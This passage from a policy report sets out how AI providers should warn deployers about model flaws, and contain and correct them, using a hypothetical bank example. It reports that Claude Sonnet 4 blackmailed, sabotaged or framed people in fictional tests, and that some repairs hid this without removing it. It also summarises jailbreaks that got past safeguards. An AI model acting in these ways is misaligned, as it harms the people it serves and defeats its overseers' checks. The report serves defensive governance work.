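Under the model bill, an AI model may be defective if its developer knew or should have known of a risk and did not give warnings "reasonably adequate" for deployers and users to avoid the harm. A provider that warned the bank on the first day would have a much better defence than one that waited. It could also expect to pay a smaller share of any damages, because the bank would then have the information too.

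That incentive could lead providers to warn too much. If each warning moves some responsibility to the deployer, a provider has reason to warn about everything, in vague terms, and let the bank work out what matters. The bill discourages this a little, since a warning that did not help anyone avoid the harm would hardly be adequate. But courts would judge that years later, and in the meantime the bank's staff might learn to ignore the warnings.

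A more serious worry is that liability could discourage providers from looking for flaws, because each test that finds one creates a record that a claimant's lawyer can request. A cautious lawyer might have advised Anthropic against its July 2026 search of old test records if each break-in it found was likely to bring a lawsuit.

The EU directive and the US bill both reduce this risk. The directive does not require proof that the manufacturer knew of the defect. A manufacturer can sometimes escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge meant that nobody could have discovered the defect, but its own staff's ignorance is not enough. The US bill directs courts to consider whether the developer's testing was reasonable. It also requires developers to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years, and lets courts draw an unfavourable conclusion if the records are missing.

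But a claimant still has to show that the model was defective, and evidence of a 1-in-10,000 fault is hard to find outside the provider's own tests. Under the directive, a court can presume a defect if a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, but a company that never ran a test has no results to hand over. A provider that tests carefully could therefore face more successful claims than a careless one, at least for flaws too rare for anyone else to notice.

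Providers may also fear that a notice will be treated as an admission of fault. Under the EU directive, a recall is one of the circumstances a court considers when deciding whether a product was defective. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident to governments under the AI Act is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm doubts that this will hold in practice. US federal courts do not accept a later repair or warning as proof that a product was defective, though state rules differ.

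A legislature could extend this protection to notices that providers promptly send to deployers. This would remove one reason for providers to stay silent, because the notice itself would not count as proof of a defect. The provider would still be liable for the flaw and for any delay in reporting it.

### Contract, regulation or liability?

The case for leaving the matter to contracts is that the bank and the provider know far more than a legislature. The bank can explain that wrong deadlines are expensive, the provider can estimate what faster notice would cost, and they can agree a price. They can also act within weeks, whereas the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems have already been postponed by 16 months. But the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic contain no duty to warn of flaws, most deployers cannot negotiate, and the cardholders who receive the wrong letters have no part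 in the negotiation.

A statutory duty would protect small deployers as well as large ones. It could also bind a model's developer when the deployer's only contract is with a cloud platform. US banking regulators have already imposed a notice duty directly on technology suppliers. Perez's study of AI incidents offers some further support for a statutory duty. It found no sign that the system was stopped in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where someone could have stopped a system that was doing informational or economic harm, the main obstacle was usually legal or institutional, not technical. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figures are approximate.

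It is hard to decide which flaws a statute should cover. The laws above apply only when there is an exploited vulnerability, a serious incident or a catastrophe, or only to listed uses, so almost none of them cover the misread deadlines. A much lower threshold could produce so many notices that deployers stop reading them. It would also spread details of unrepaired flaws to thousands of companies, and some of those details would reach attackers.

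Under liability law, a court can decide afterwards whether a provider behaved reasonably, so legislators don't have to foresee and define every flaw. Liability also makes a provider take account of harm to people who are not its customers. But it is weak in the bank example, where about 20 people a day each lose a modest sum, few realise why, and hardly any would sue. The EU directive excludes their losses and the bank's. A provider that considered only its likely legal bills would therefore have almost no reason to disclose the flaw.

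A statute is a better way to require notice than a contract or liability, because it would cover small companies that cannot negotiate for a warning. The price of emergency help and the amount of compensation can be left to contracts, since they vary with the deployer. Liability is most useful against a provider that hides a dangerous flaw, because a fine for late notice might cost that provider less than telling its customers.

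## When should a provider notify deployers, and what should the notice say?

A provider should warn deployers within 24 hours of reproducing a dangerous flaw, and no later than 72 hours after a credible report. The 72-hour limit applies even if the provider has not reproduced the flaw, unless it has good evidence that the report is wrong. The first notice can be short, as long as deployers can tell from it whether they have an affected version and what to do for now. If attackers could exploit the flaw, the provider can warn the most exposed deployers first and temporarily withhold the technique for exploiting it.

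Much of the approach to notifying deployers borrows from software security, where finders, vendors and sometimes a neutral coordinator agree on who learns of a vulnerability, what they learn and when. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes this practice. It comes from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such cases since 1988.

### What starts the clock

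The duty could start when the provider suspects a flaw, when it reproduces the flaw, or when it confirms that someone has suffered harm. Waiting for harm burdens the provider least and causes the fewest false alarms, but the bank would hear nothing while the wrong letters went out. Starting at suspicion gives the earliest warning, but many warnings would be mistaken. If the duty starts at reproduction, staff have already made the model fail again under known conditions, so they have something definite to tell the bank.

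But rare flaws are hard to reproduce. If a provider makes 10,000 calls to check a report of a 1-in-10,000 flaw, it still has a 37% chance of never seeing the flaw, so a failure to reproduce it does not refute the report. A provider could keep testing in good faith for weeks, which is why the duty also needs the 72-hour limit. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend that people who report bad outputs also state how often those outputs appear for relevant prompts. The provider could use that figure to work out how many test calls it needs.

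Suppose the provider must give notice within 48 hours of reproducing the flaw, the limit Anthropic already accepts for breaches of personal data. At about 20 bad outcomes a day, about 40 disputes would go wrong before the bank could act. If the cloud platform took another day to pass the notice on, the total would be 60. If the provider had also spent three days reproducing the flaw, the total would be 120, and correcting them would cost the bank $36,000 at the $300 per dispute assumed in section 3. Under the 72-hour limit, with a platform that forwards notices at once, the total would be 60.

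Each day saved is therefore worth about $6,000 to this bank and $600,000 to 100 banks like it. Staff who write a notice in a hurry will get some things wrong, but a provider can label a fact as uncertain and correct it the next day. In July 2026, OpenAI managed to warn Hugging Face on the same day it made the connection.

### Which flaws qualify

If providers had to report every flaw, deployers would receive too many trivial notices. Letting providers decide what to report would avoid that, but each provider would be judging its own product. A fixed list of reportable harms would be easier to enforce, but the next harm to occur would probably not be on it.

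The threshold could instead depend on the type of failure. If a model leaks data, takes an action nobody authorised or lets a user bypass a safeguard, one reproducible example should be enough to require notice. For other kinds of mistakes, the provider should give notice when the error rate on an identifiable kind of task is well above the documented rate or has clearly risen since the previous version. The misread deadlines would meet that test. In both cases the provider would have to consider foreseeable uses of the model, because it often doesn't know how deployers are using it.

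A provider could evade the rate test by documenting very pessimistic error rates. Customers would see those rates when choosing a model, which should discourage this practice a little. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle disputes over whether something is a flaw. A panel would be too slow to decide whether to send an urgent warning, but it could review a sample of the flaws a provider chose not to disclose.

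### Who should receive the notice

It is safer for the provider to notify every deployer on an affected version and let them decide whether the notice matters to them. Notifying only deployers whose use matches the flaw would spare the makers of a recipe app a warning about refund tools, but it would miss affected deployers whose use the provider had guessed wrongly.

When the bank buys through a platform, someone at the platform may want to check and rewrite the notice before passing it on. A day's delay would mean about 20 more disputes for the bank. The platform could instead forward the provider's message automatically to each customer's security contact, then follow up with anything specific to its own service, such as the date it will install a correction.

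The bank also has to watch for notices. If one arrives at six on a Friday evening and nobody opens it until nine on Monday morning, about 50 more disputes go wrong. The provider's duty should therefore depend on the deployer registering a contact that someone watches at all hours. The original edition of the CERT guide (Software Engineering Institute, 2017) warns that even a well-kept contact list can miss people who need to act, and recommends publishing at least a basic announcement as well as contacting customers directly.

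### A usable first notice

The Software Engineering Institute quotes a US Federal Trade Commission complaint against the computer maker ASUS. The commission alleged, among other failures, that ASUS had not given consumers adequate notice of known vulnerabilities, steps to reduce the risk, or available updates.

A December 2025 notice about React, a widely used software library for building websites, covered all three subjects on a single page. It described a vulnerability that let outsiders run their own code on a website's server without logging in. React (2025) listed four affected versions and three corrected ones, with commands for installing the corrections. It also explained who was not affected, such as users whose React code does not run on a server, so many readers could stop there.

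A notice about a model needs more detail because the flaw may appear only for certain inputs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues in the FLARE-AI study that, to fix a reported flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location, which determines the local law. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Deployers need the same precision in a provider's notice.

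The example below is a first notice about the invented deadline flaw.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | Version released on 3 March. The January version is not affected. |
| Access routes | Our own service and both cloud platforms. We have not tested the phone app. |
| Dates | Flaw present since 3 March. We reproduced it on 9 March. |
| Conditions | Requests to work out a deadline from two or more dates. About 1 such answer in 50 is wrong. |
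| Severity | High if a wrong date can cost someone money or a legal right. The errors look plausible. No attacker is needed and no data is exposed. |
| Interim steps | Calculate deadlines in ordinary software, have staff check these answers, or return to the January version. |
| Unknown | The cause, the effect in languages other than English, and the date of a correction. |
| Contact | A named response team, a phone line open at all hours and a reference number. |
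| Next update | 18:00 UTC tomorrow, even if we have nothing new to report. |

The "Conditions" entry saves the bank the most work. Suppose 0.5% of its 200,000 daily calls involve this kind of date calculation. Of those 1,000 calls, 1 in 50 goes wrong, or 20 a day. The bank can send those 1,000 to its staff and leave the other 199,000 alone. If the notice gave only the overall error rate of 1 in 10,000, the bank would have to check every call or switch the model off.

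If the provider does not know the conditions on the first day, it should send the notice anyway and add them in an update. If updates come only when something changes, the bank cannot tell whether silence means that nothing has happened or that nobody is working on the problem. Updates at fixed times avoid this, though they take some staff time. A daily update until containment, then a weekly one, seems reasonable.

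If an update adds affected versions or uses, the provider should also send it to deployers whom the first notice excluded. The provider should declare the flaw corrected separately for each access route, because a fix can reach some routes later than others. In September 2025, Anthropic marked the incident resolved before Claude's routing fix had reached Bedrock.

### Does a warning help attackers?

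A provider that tells thousands of deployers about a flaw will probably end up telling attackers too. If each recipient independently has a chance *q* of leaking the notice, the chance that at least one of *N* recipients leaks it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. If *q* is 0.1%, the risk is about 1% with ten recipients and more than 99% with 5,000.

Attackers can act on a warning quickly. Within hours of React's public notice, they were scanning for vulnerable websites and trying to break into them, according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. React had withheld the technical details, but Davidson (2025), who found the vulnerability, recorded in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that a working method of attack was circulating publicly after about 30 hours. React's users could install a fix on the first day, whereas deployers of a model might wait months for one, and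 an attacker might only need to paste a line of text.

This is a good reason for caution about flaws that people can exploit, such as the refund string, but not for keeping quiet about the misread deadlines, because knowing about them doesn't help an attacker. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction. Transluce handles exploitable vulnerabilities much as software security researchers do, with advance notice to developers, and puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

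Keeping a flaw secret also protects people for only a limited time, because someone else may find it. The Software Engineering Institute collected estimates of how often other people independently find the same software vulnerability. The yearly estimates ranged from about 6%, in a collection of undisclosed vulnerabilities, to 22% for Android phones. Those figures predate AI tools that search for vulnerabilities. According to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, starting in January 2027 Anthropic will give other companies 30 days, down from 90, before it discloses serious vulnerabilities that Claude finds in their products. The policy does not cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

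One way software companies warn people without telling everyone at once is to start with the companies that can protect others. React began working with hosting companies on 1 December, two days before its public notice. Researchers reported two related vulnerabilities on 3 and 4 December. React (2025) told the hosting companies about them on 8 December, protections were running by 10 December, and the public notice followed on 11 December. A model provider could similarly ask cloud platforms to block the refund string, which would protect the bank before anyone there knew about the flaw. But a filter may miss a reworded string, and it doesn't protect deployers who run the model themselves. React told its users not to depend on the hosting companies' measures.

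Providers can also notify a few trusted recipients in confidence. Microsoft gives selected security companies early details of flaws in its products so that they can prepare protections. According to the think tank FDD (2025), Microsoft sent them information about a vulnerability in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, three times between 24 June and 7 July 2025, and attacks began on 7 July. The timing does not prove a leak, but Microsoft investigated the possibility and then restricted early access for companies in countries that make them report vulnerabilities to the government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those companies now receive a general written description instead of sample attack code, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

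Banks have reporting duties too, so a provider's confidentiality terms would have to let a bank inform its regulator.

Choosing whom to notify is also a question of fairness. The Software Engineering Institute asks what criteria anyone should use to notify one service provider and not another. What the model can do in a deployment, such as move money or control equipment, is a better criterion than the customer's size, which providers will be tempted to use. A small lender whose model can issue refunds needs the warning as much as a large bank does. Providers should publish this criterion in advance. CERT/CC suggests that for critical infrastructure it may be better to extend coordination to the organisations that run the systems.

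*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to let software maintainers decide who learns first about flaws its AI finds in their software. That makes sense when an outsider finds the flaw. When the flaw is in a model, the provider fills the maintainer's role, and it has commercial reasons to favour some customers or to tell nobody.

The provider can also tell deployers how to protect themselves without describing the attack. For example, it could tell the bank to have a person approve every refund until further notice, which would stop the refund string from working. But without knowing the string, the bank could not search its records for earlier attacks or test whether its other safeguards hold.

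Security specialists disagree about how much even a vague warning gives away. The Software Engineering Institute advises "Don't tease", because a skilled person who knows that a feature has a vulnerability can often find it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, takes more risk. Since July 2025, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it has announced which company received the report, which product is affected and when the 90-day disclosure deadline expires. Willis (2025) explains that this alerts companies further down the supply chain, which have to build the fix into their own products. Project Zero was still publishing these details in November 2026 (*Reporting Transparency*).

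However, its entries are as broad as "macOS Frameworks". A warning about refund approvals narrows the search for the flaw much more, and anyone with an account can try thousands of prompts on a hosted model. Withholding the technique will probably delay its discovery by days rather than months.

If a flaw is exploitable, the provider should block the attack centrally if it can, and within 24 hours tell every deployer whose system meets the published criterion how to protect it. It should notify all other deployers within a week, or immediately if attacks begin. Some deployers would still be exposed for up to seven days without knowing it. This is unfair to them, but less unfair than telling them nothing until a fix is ready.

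### Too many alarms, too few tests

Provisional warnings will sometimes be wrong, and staff who receive too many will stop reading them. Whether they are worth sending depends on the deployer. Suppose it costs the bank $4,000 in staff time to check a warning, and hearing about a real flaw three days sooner saves up to $18,000. At that maximum saving, the warnings pay for themselves if more than about 22% prove correct.

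A deployer that makes 500 calls a day would lose only about $45 on average over the same three days, so checking an uncertain warning at the same cost would never be worthwhile. Deployers should therefore be able to choose between receiving all warnings and only confirmed ones. Some will choose the confirmed-only setting and forget about it, so confirmed notices of the most severe flaws should reach everyone, whatever their setting.

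A duty to disclose known flaws gives providers a reason not to look for them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) analyses a model in which firms choose how much to find out about their products' risks. Customers benefit when firms have to reveal what they know, but firms find out more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results. This effect can be large enough to make voluntary disclosure better for society overall.

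The result depends on who pays for the harm. In their earlier working paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) found the same effect when firms are liable only for negligence. The effect disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays whether or not it was careless and so has nothing to gain by hiding a risk. The bank's provider doesn't face that liability for the bank's financial losses, because the EU's product liability rules exclude them and the standard contracts give the bank little compensation.

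Regulators or customers could respond by requiring a minimum set of tests for each new version, with records of the results. A duty to notify would be unlikely to stop testing altogether, because AI companies need to find out where a model fails in order to improve it. But it might stop the optional searches for rare flaws, which would have found this one. Counting a credible report from an outsider as knowledge of the flaw therefore helps, because a provider cannot avoid learning about a flaw that someone else has documented and sent to it.

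### How reports reach providers, and where they stop

That safeguard works only if outsiders' reports arrive, and the evidence is not encouraging. Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI study examined 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many researchers who study AI flaws did not know about the available reporting routes, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only two included a question about whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or soon would, although recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first.

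Eight of the 12 systems had some way of coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who finds a flaw common to several models has to report it to each developer separately.

A report may never reach the model's developer. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that 36% of AI vendors had no disclosure channel, and that 48% of model providers ran a disclosure programme for AI flaws, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. It recommends that vendors who build on someone else's model either forward relevant reports or tell people where to send them. The bank should do the same with its customers' complaints, because it may be the only organisation that can see several wrong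 deadlines together and recognise a pattern.

FLARE-AI is a form that a reporter fills in once and can then send to many recipients. If the reporter names a model, the software adds the relevant developers, security teams, coordinators and databases to the distribution list. The list does not include deployers such as the bank, so the system could alert providers to a flaw sooner without speeding up the bank's warning.

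An earlier proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), goes further. It called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who report in good faith, and better infrastructure for distributing reports to everyone affected. Longpre and Appel describe that infrastructure as a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass reports to developers, hosting services, government agencies and companies that build applications, and, after a delay, to the public.

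Such a centre would be most useful for flaws that several providers' models share, since no single provider knows all the deployers. But a central store of uncorrected flaws would attract attackers, a risk that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. (FLARE-AI keeps no copies of reports by default.) Going through the centre would also delay warnings, and about 20 more of the bank's disputes would be affected for each day it took to assess a report. Providers should therefore warn their own customers directly and inform the centre at the same time.

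### When nobody knows who runs the model

A company that publishes a model's weights often has no list of users to notify. CERT/CC faced an extreme version of this problem when it warned about a weakness in all classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained with a very common method. It could not identify all the developers who used the method, or even tell which products contained such a model.

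Providers of open-weight models should therefore publish the notice where users are likely to look, starting with the model's download page, and keep a mailing list that any deployer can join without giving a reason. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a shared list, in which organisations subscribe to a tag such as "Llama 3.3" and receive every flaw report with that tag. A company that has fine-tuned a model could subscribe to the original model's tag and warn its own users. The library that hosts the files could also message the accounts that downloaded them, though this would miss anyone who got a copy elsewhere.

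None of this guarantees that anyone will act. Thousands of public projects contained models that a security database had already flagged (see section 1). A deployer that chooses open weights has to make sure someone watches for warnings, and its contract with whoever installed the model should specify who.

The publisher also cannot block an attack centrally, and a public notice reaches attackers at the same time as deployers. Leaving the attack technique out of the notice is almost the only precaution left, but it is weak because attackers can study the weights on their own machines for as long as they like.

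Some publishers also sell hosted access to the same model, and they can contact those customers directly. If they do so before posting the public notice, paying customers are protected while everyone running a free copy stays exposed. For a flaw that nobody can exploit, such as the misread deadlines, the publisher has no security reason to delay the public notice, so it should notify both groups on the same day.

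## How quickly can a provider contain and correct a flaw?

A provider can often contain a flaw in a hosted model within a day or two, but correcting it may take months and may fix only the reported failures. Containment and correction therefore need separate deadlines. A reasonable rule would allow 48 hours for containment and require a published plan for correcting the flaw in at most 90 days.

### Measures that take hours or days

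The quickest way to contain a flaw is to switch off the feature or tool where it appears. If the bank's model sends the same refund twice, the bank can disconnect the refund tool and have staff send refunds by hand. The provider cannot disconnect that tool, because the bank connected it. The provider could stop the model from using any tools, but that would also break deployments that work properly.

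Switching off a feature does not fully fix a flaw that has spread beyond it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. While training a model for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI accidentally rewarded metaphors about goblins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The mentions fell after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. But a third of them had come from elsewhere, and the next model, GPT-5.5, mentioned goblins more often although it never had the personality.

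A filter checks the prompt before the model receives it, or the output before the user does, and blocks any text that matches. An engineer can write a filter for one exact string in minutes, but it misses any rewording. A classifier trained to recognise a kind of request catches more variants but takes longer to build. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier was ready within about three weeks, but it flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

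Filters built quickly tend to be too broad. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, a classifier redirected almost all biology queries to a less capable model. Staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. By 7 August, they had cut these redirections by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

False alarms would be a serious problem for the bank because its flaw is so rare. If a filter caught 18 of the 20 daily errors but wrongly stopped 1% of other calls, it would block about 2,000 legitimate calls a day. If the provider states in its notice that only date calculations are affected, the bank can apply the filter to just the 1,000 calls that involve them and get about 10 false alarms a day. But a filter can detect a wrong deadline only by calculating the right one, so the bank might as well use ordinary software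 for the calculation.

Changing the model's standing instructions can also take only hours. By Sunday 27 April 2025, OpenAI knew that its updated model was flattering users, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's instructions to reduce the harm. It did not publish a figure for how well this worked. Changing the instructions does not remove the model's underlying tendency, and a change to ChatGPT's instructions does not affect a bank that writes its own. The provider would have to send the bank suggested wording, which might also change answers unrelated to the flaw.

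OpenAI began a rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. A rollback works only if the provider can still run an earlier version that lacks the flaw. It also brings back any flaws that the newer version had corrected.

### Measures that take weeks or months

Further training changes the model itself and sometimes needs very little data. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes three models that were deliberately damaged by training on 500 harmful examples, after which attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 99% of the time. Training on a single safe example cut this rate to between 0% and 16%, slightly below each model's original rate. But these models had behaved fairly safely before the damage, so the training only had to restore what they had already learned, whereas a model that has never handled overlapping deadlines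 correctly would have to learn to do so for the first time.

Finding the cause can take much longer than the training. OpenAI first clearly saw the goblin pattern in November 2025 but traced it to the Nerdy training only after launching GPT-5.4 the following March. It then removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data.

A replacement model can correct faults that further training does not fix, but it can also inherit them. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, so it had the same habit. Five months after staff first saw the pattern, OpenAI still had to contain it in the newest model by adding an instruction to its coding tool.

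Withdrawing a model is quick, but it should be the last resort because deployers lose access altogether. On 12 June 2026, after learning of the Amazon finding, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access through its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on cloud platforms as quickly as possible. If the bank had lost its model for those 19 days, it would have had to handle 3.8 million calls some other way to avoid about 380 errors.

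### Why a repair may be incomplete

Training on reported failures can stop those failures without fixing the wider problem. In Anthropic's study *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime at an average rate of 22% in fictional tests. The team generated similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the model's values lowered it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

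By that measure, the flaw was almost gone. But training on scenarios similar to the tests did not improve the model's results in automated audits that looked for misbehaviour in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such repairs risky because they make misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

Training data that looked much less like the tests worked better. It consisted of conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave careful answers. This data matched the best earlier result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in an audit. Anthropic saw the same limits in a model it released, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on scenarios like the tests. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than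 the later Claude Opus 4.5.

These experiments dealt with a broad failing, and a narrow one may be easier to repair. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific way around a safeguard. The bank's flaw could be broad or narrow. If the model misreads only one date format, training it on examples in that format might fix the flaw. But if it reasons badly about deadlines in general, the retrained model could pass every reported case and still fail on the next type of dispute.

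A repair can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Safety training blocks over 95% of unsafe prompts on some standard tests but has this side effect, according to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026). *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) measured it in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. As the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered fell from 48% to 16%. With 1,024 examples, the model answered 71% of these requests if the examples gave only reasons, compared with 24% if they gave only refusals. It still turned down nearly all harmful requests. A careless repair for the refund string could make the bank's model refuse genuine refunds.

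A correction made through training could also change behaviour that is unrelated to the flaw but that deployers may rely on, such as the format of a letter that the bank's other software has to read. Training can have side effects of this kind. OpenAI rewarded goblin metaphors only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet the metaphors increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off.

### Thirty days at the bank

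Suppose the provider learns of the deadline flaw at the start of day 1. If nobody acts, the usual 20 bad outcomes a day add up to 600 in 30 days. If a filter starts at the end of day 1 and stops 90% of the errors, there are 20 bad outcomes on the first day and 2 on each of the next 29, or 78 in total. The table adds three other cases and uses section 3's figure of $300 for correcting a dispute.

| What the provider does | Bad outcomes in 30 days | Cost to the bank |
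|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | $180,000 |
| Full correction after 10 days, no filter | 200 | $60,000 |
| 90% filter after 7 days | 186 | $55,800 |
| 90% filter after 1 day | 78 | $23,400 |
| 90% filter after 1 day, full correction after 10 days | 38 | $11,400 |

Without a filter, a provider would have to fully correct the flaw within four days to do as well as with the one-day filter. Each day's delay in starting the filter adds 18 bad outcomes, while each day's delay in the correction after that adds only 2. A single 30-day deadline for fixing the flaw would not account for this difference. A provider could meet it by working on a correction for 30 days without containing the flaw, while 600 disputes went wrong.

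Even with the filter, the provider needs to correct the flaw, because at 2 bad outcomes a day the total would reach 600 in under ten months.

The calculation assumes that the bank can use the filter immediately, that staff correctly handle every call it stops, and that it keeps stopping 90% of errors. It leaves out false alarms. The 90% figure is plausible for misread dates, since nobody is trying to get them past the filter. It would probably not hold for the refund string, because attackers would look for wording that the filter misses.

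### Deadlines used for software

On 10 June 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, set new deadlines for federal agencies to repair vulnerabilities, partly because AI may shorten the time between the release of an update and the first attacks (CISA, 2026). Agencies must start following the deadlines by 7 December.

CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out a 14-day deadline for agencies to repair a vulnerability that attackers are known to be exploiting. The deadline drops to three days if at least two of these are also true: the system is open to the public internet, attackers can automate the attack, and the attack gives them full control. In most of these three-day cases, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. Deadlines for other vulnerabilities range from three days to the next major upgrade.

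These rules govern the organisations that install updates, so they mostly assume that a fix exists. The rules of FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, are closer to a model provider's situation. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) distinguishes *mitigation*, which reduces the risk, from *remediation*, which eliminates the vulnerability. These correspond closely to containment and correction. Cloud companies can use either to reduce a vulnerability's potential impact. The maximum time allowed ranges from 12 hours to 192 days, depending on the class of service, the severity of the vulnerability and how easily attackers could reach and exploit it.

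Under FedRAMP (2026), mitigation can move a vulnerability out of the most urgent category. But if attackers are known to be exploiting it, FedRAMP still expects remediation by the government's deadline, even after full mitigation. Model providers should follow the same principle. A working filter can give them more time to correct a flaw, but they should still correct it.

The common 90-day period works differently, because the person who found the vulnerability enforces it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix, after which the team publishes the details even if there is no fix. The team may allow up to 14 more days if a fix is nearly ready, and cuts the period to 7 days if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability. If the vendor meets the 90-day deadline, users get 30 days to install the fix before publication, according to Willis.

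The 90-day disclosure period is getting shorter. Anthropic has cut it to 30 days for serious vulnerabilities, and its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 45 days for all others. The deadlines are shorter because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, according to Zorz (2026) in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

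That reason applies to the refund string, which anyone with an account could find by accident, but not to the misread deadlines, because an attacker gains nothing from finding them. The worry that a vendor will put off repairs applies to both, and it is stronger for models because a deployer that cannot see a flaw cannot complain about the delay. But the threat of publication is often missing. If the provider's own testers find the flaw, no outsider is waiting to publish it. Outsiders who find *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, often have no formal way to report them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* points out that most AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

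The assumption that a specific fix exists is the one that transfers least well to AI systems. Transluce treats a weakness in an AI system as a security vulnerability only if a feasible technical fix exists.

The time allowed for installing a fix matters as much for models as for other software. Project Zero calls the delay between a supplier's fix and its arrival in other companies' products the "upstream patch gap", according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*. Claude's routing fix was delayed in this way on Amazon Bedrock, so a provider should count as having met its containment deadline only when the measure works on the platform the bank uses.

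### Fixed dates or a published plan?

A fixed deadline suits containment because compliance is easy to check and a provider that hosts a model can always do something within 48 hours, even if that means switching off a feature. If no targeted measure works, the provider should offer an earlier version or let the deployer decide whether to stop using the model. For open-weight models, the deadline should apply to publishing a measure that deployers can use.

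Anthropic has promised to "immediately begin" deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks once it has confirmed their severity. The promise does not commit Anthropic to finishing the deployment, and it lets Anthropic decide how severe a jailbreak is.

A shared severity scale would make such promises easier to compare. Anthropic has published an early draft, written with other companies, that rates jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to use and discover. Anthropic argues that the jailbreak behind Fable 5's suspension was minor because every model it tested could produce the same attack code. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a similar rating system in November (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). But these scales rate only jailbreaks, so they would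 not cover a model that misreads dates with no attacker involved. Deadlines for deployers should therefore use the wider definition of a dangerous flaw from section 6.

Providers also have a reason to rate flaws too low. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) warns that a cloud company risks its certification if it recklessly or deliberately underrates flaws. A model contract could treat a deliberately low rating as a missed deadline.

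Fixed deadlines work less well for correction than for containment. Nobody can promise to find the cause of a behaviour within 30 days, and a provider in a hurry might train on the reported examples and declare the flaw fixed. Such a fix could look convincing. Kutasov and colleagues' first method brought the test rate down to about 1%, but the audits showed no improvement.

Alternatively, the provider could send deployers a plan within 14 days of its first notice. The plan would give the suspected cause, the intended correction, the tests that will show whether it worked, and a date for each step. The weakness is that the provider chooses the dates and can keep moving them. FedRAMP limits such delays for cloud companies that are late in adopting its new rules. They can keep their certification under a corrective action plan, with notice to all federal agencies, but only until 7 March 2027,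 when FedRAMP will revoke it.

Model providers need a similar cut-off. A provider should correct the flaw or withdraw the version within 90 days. If it does neither, it should give each deployer a written account of the remaining risk and a new deadline. OpenAI already expects its suppliers to fix serious vulnerabilities within 60 days or explain the remaining risk. The 90-day limit is a compromise. The goblin case took longer, but without a limit a provider could leave a filter in place indefinitely.

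### When is a flaw closed?

A filter can contain a flaw, but to close it the provider should show that the model passes the tests below. The pass marks apply to the case of the bank's misread deadlines.

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
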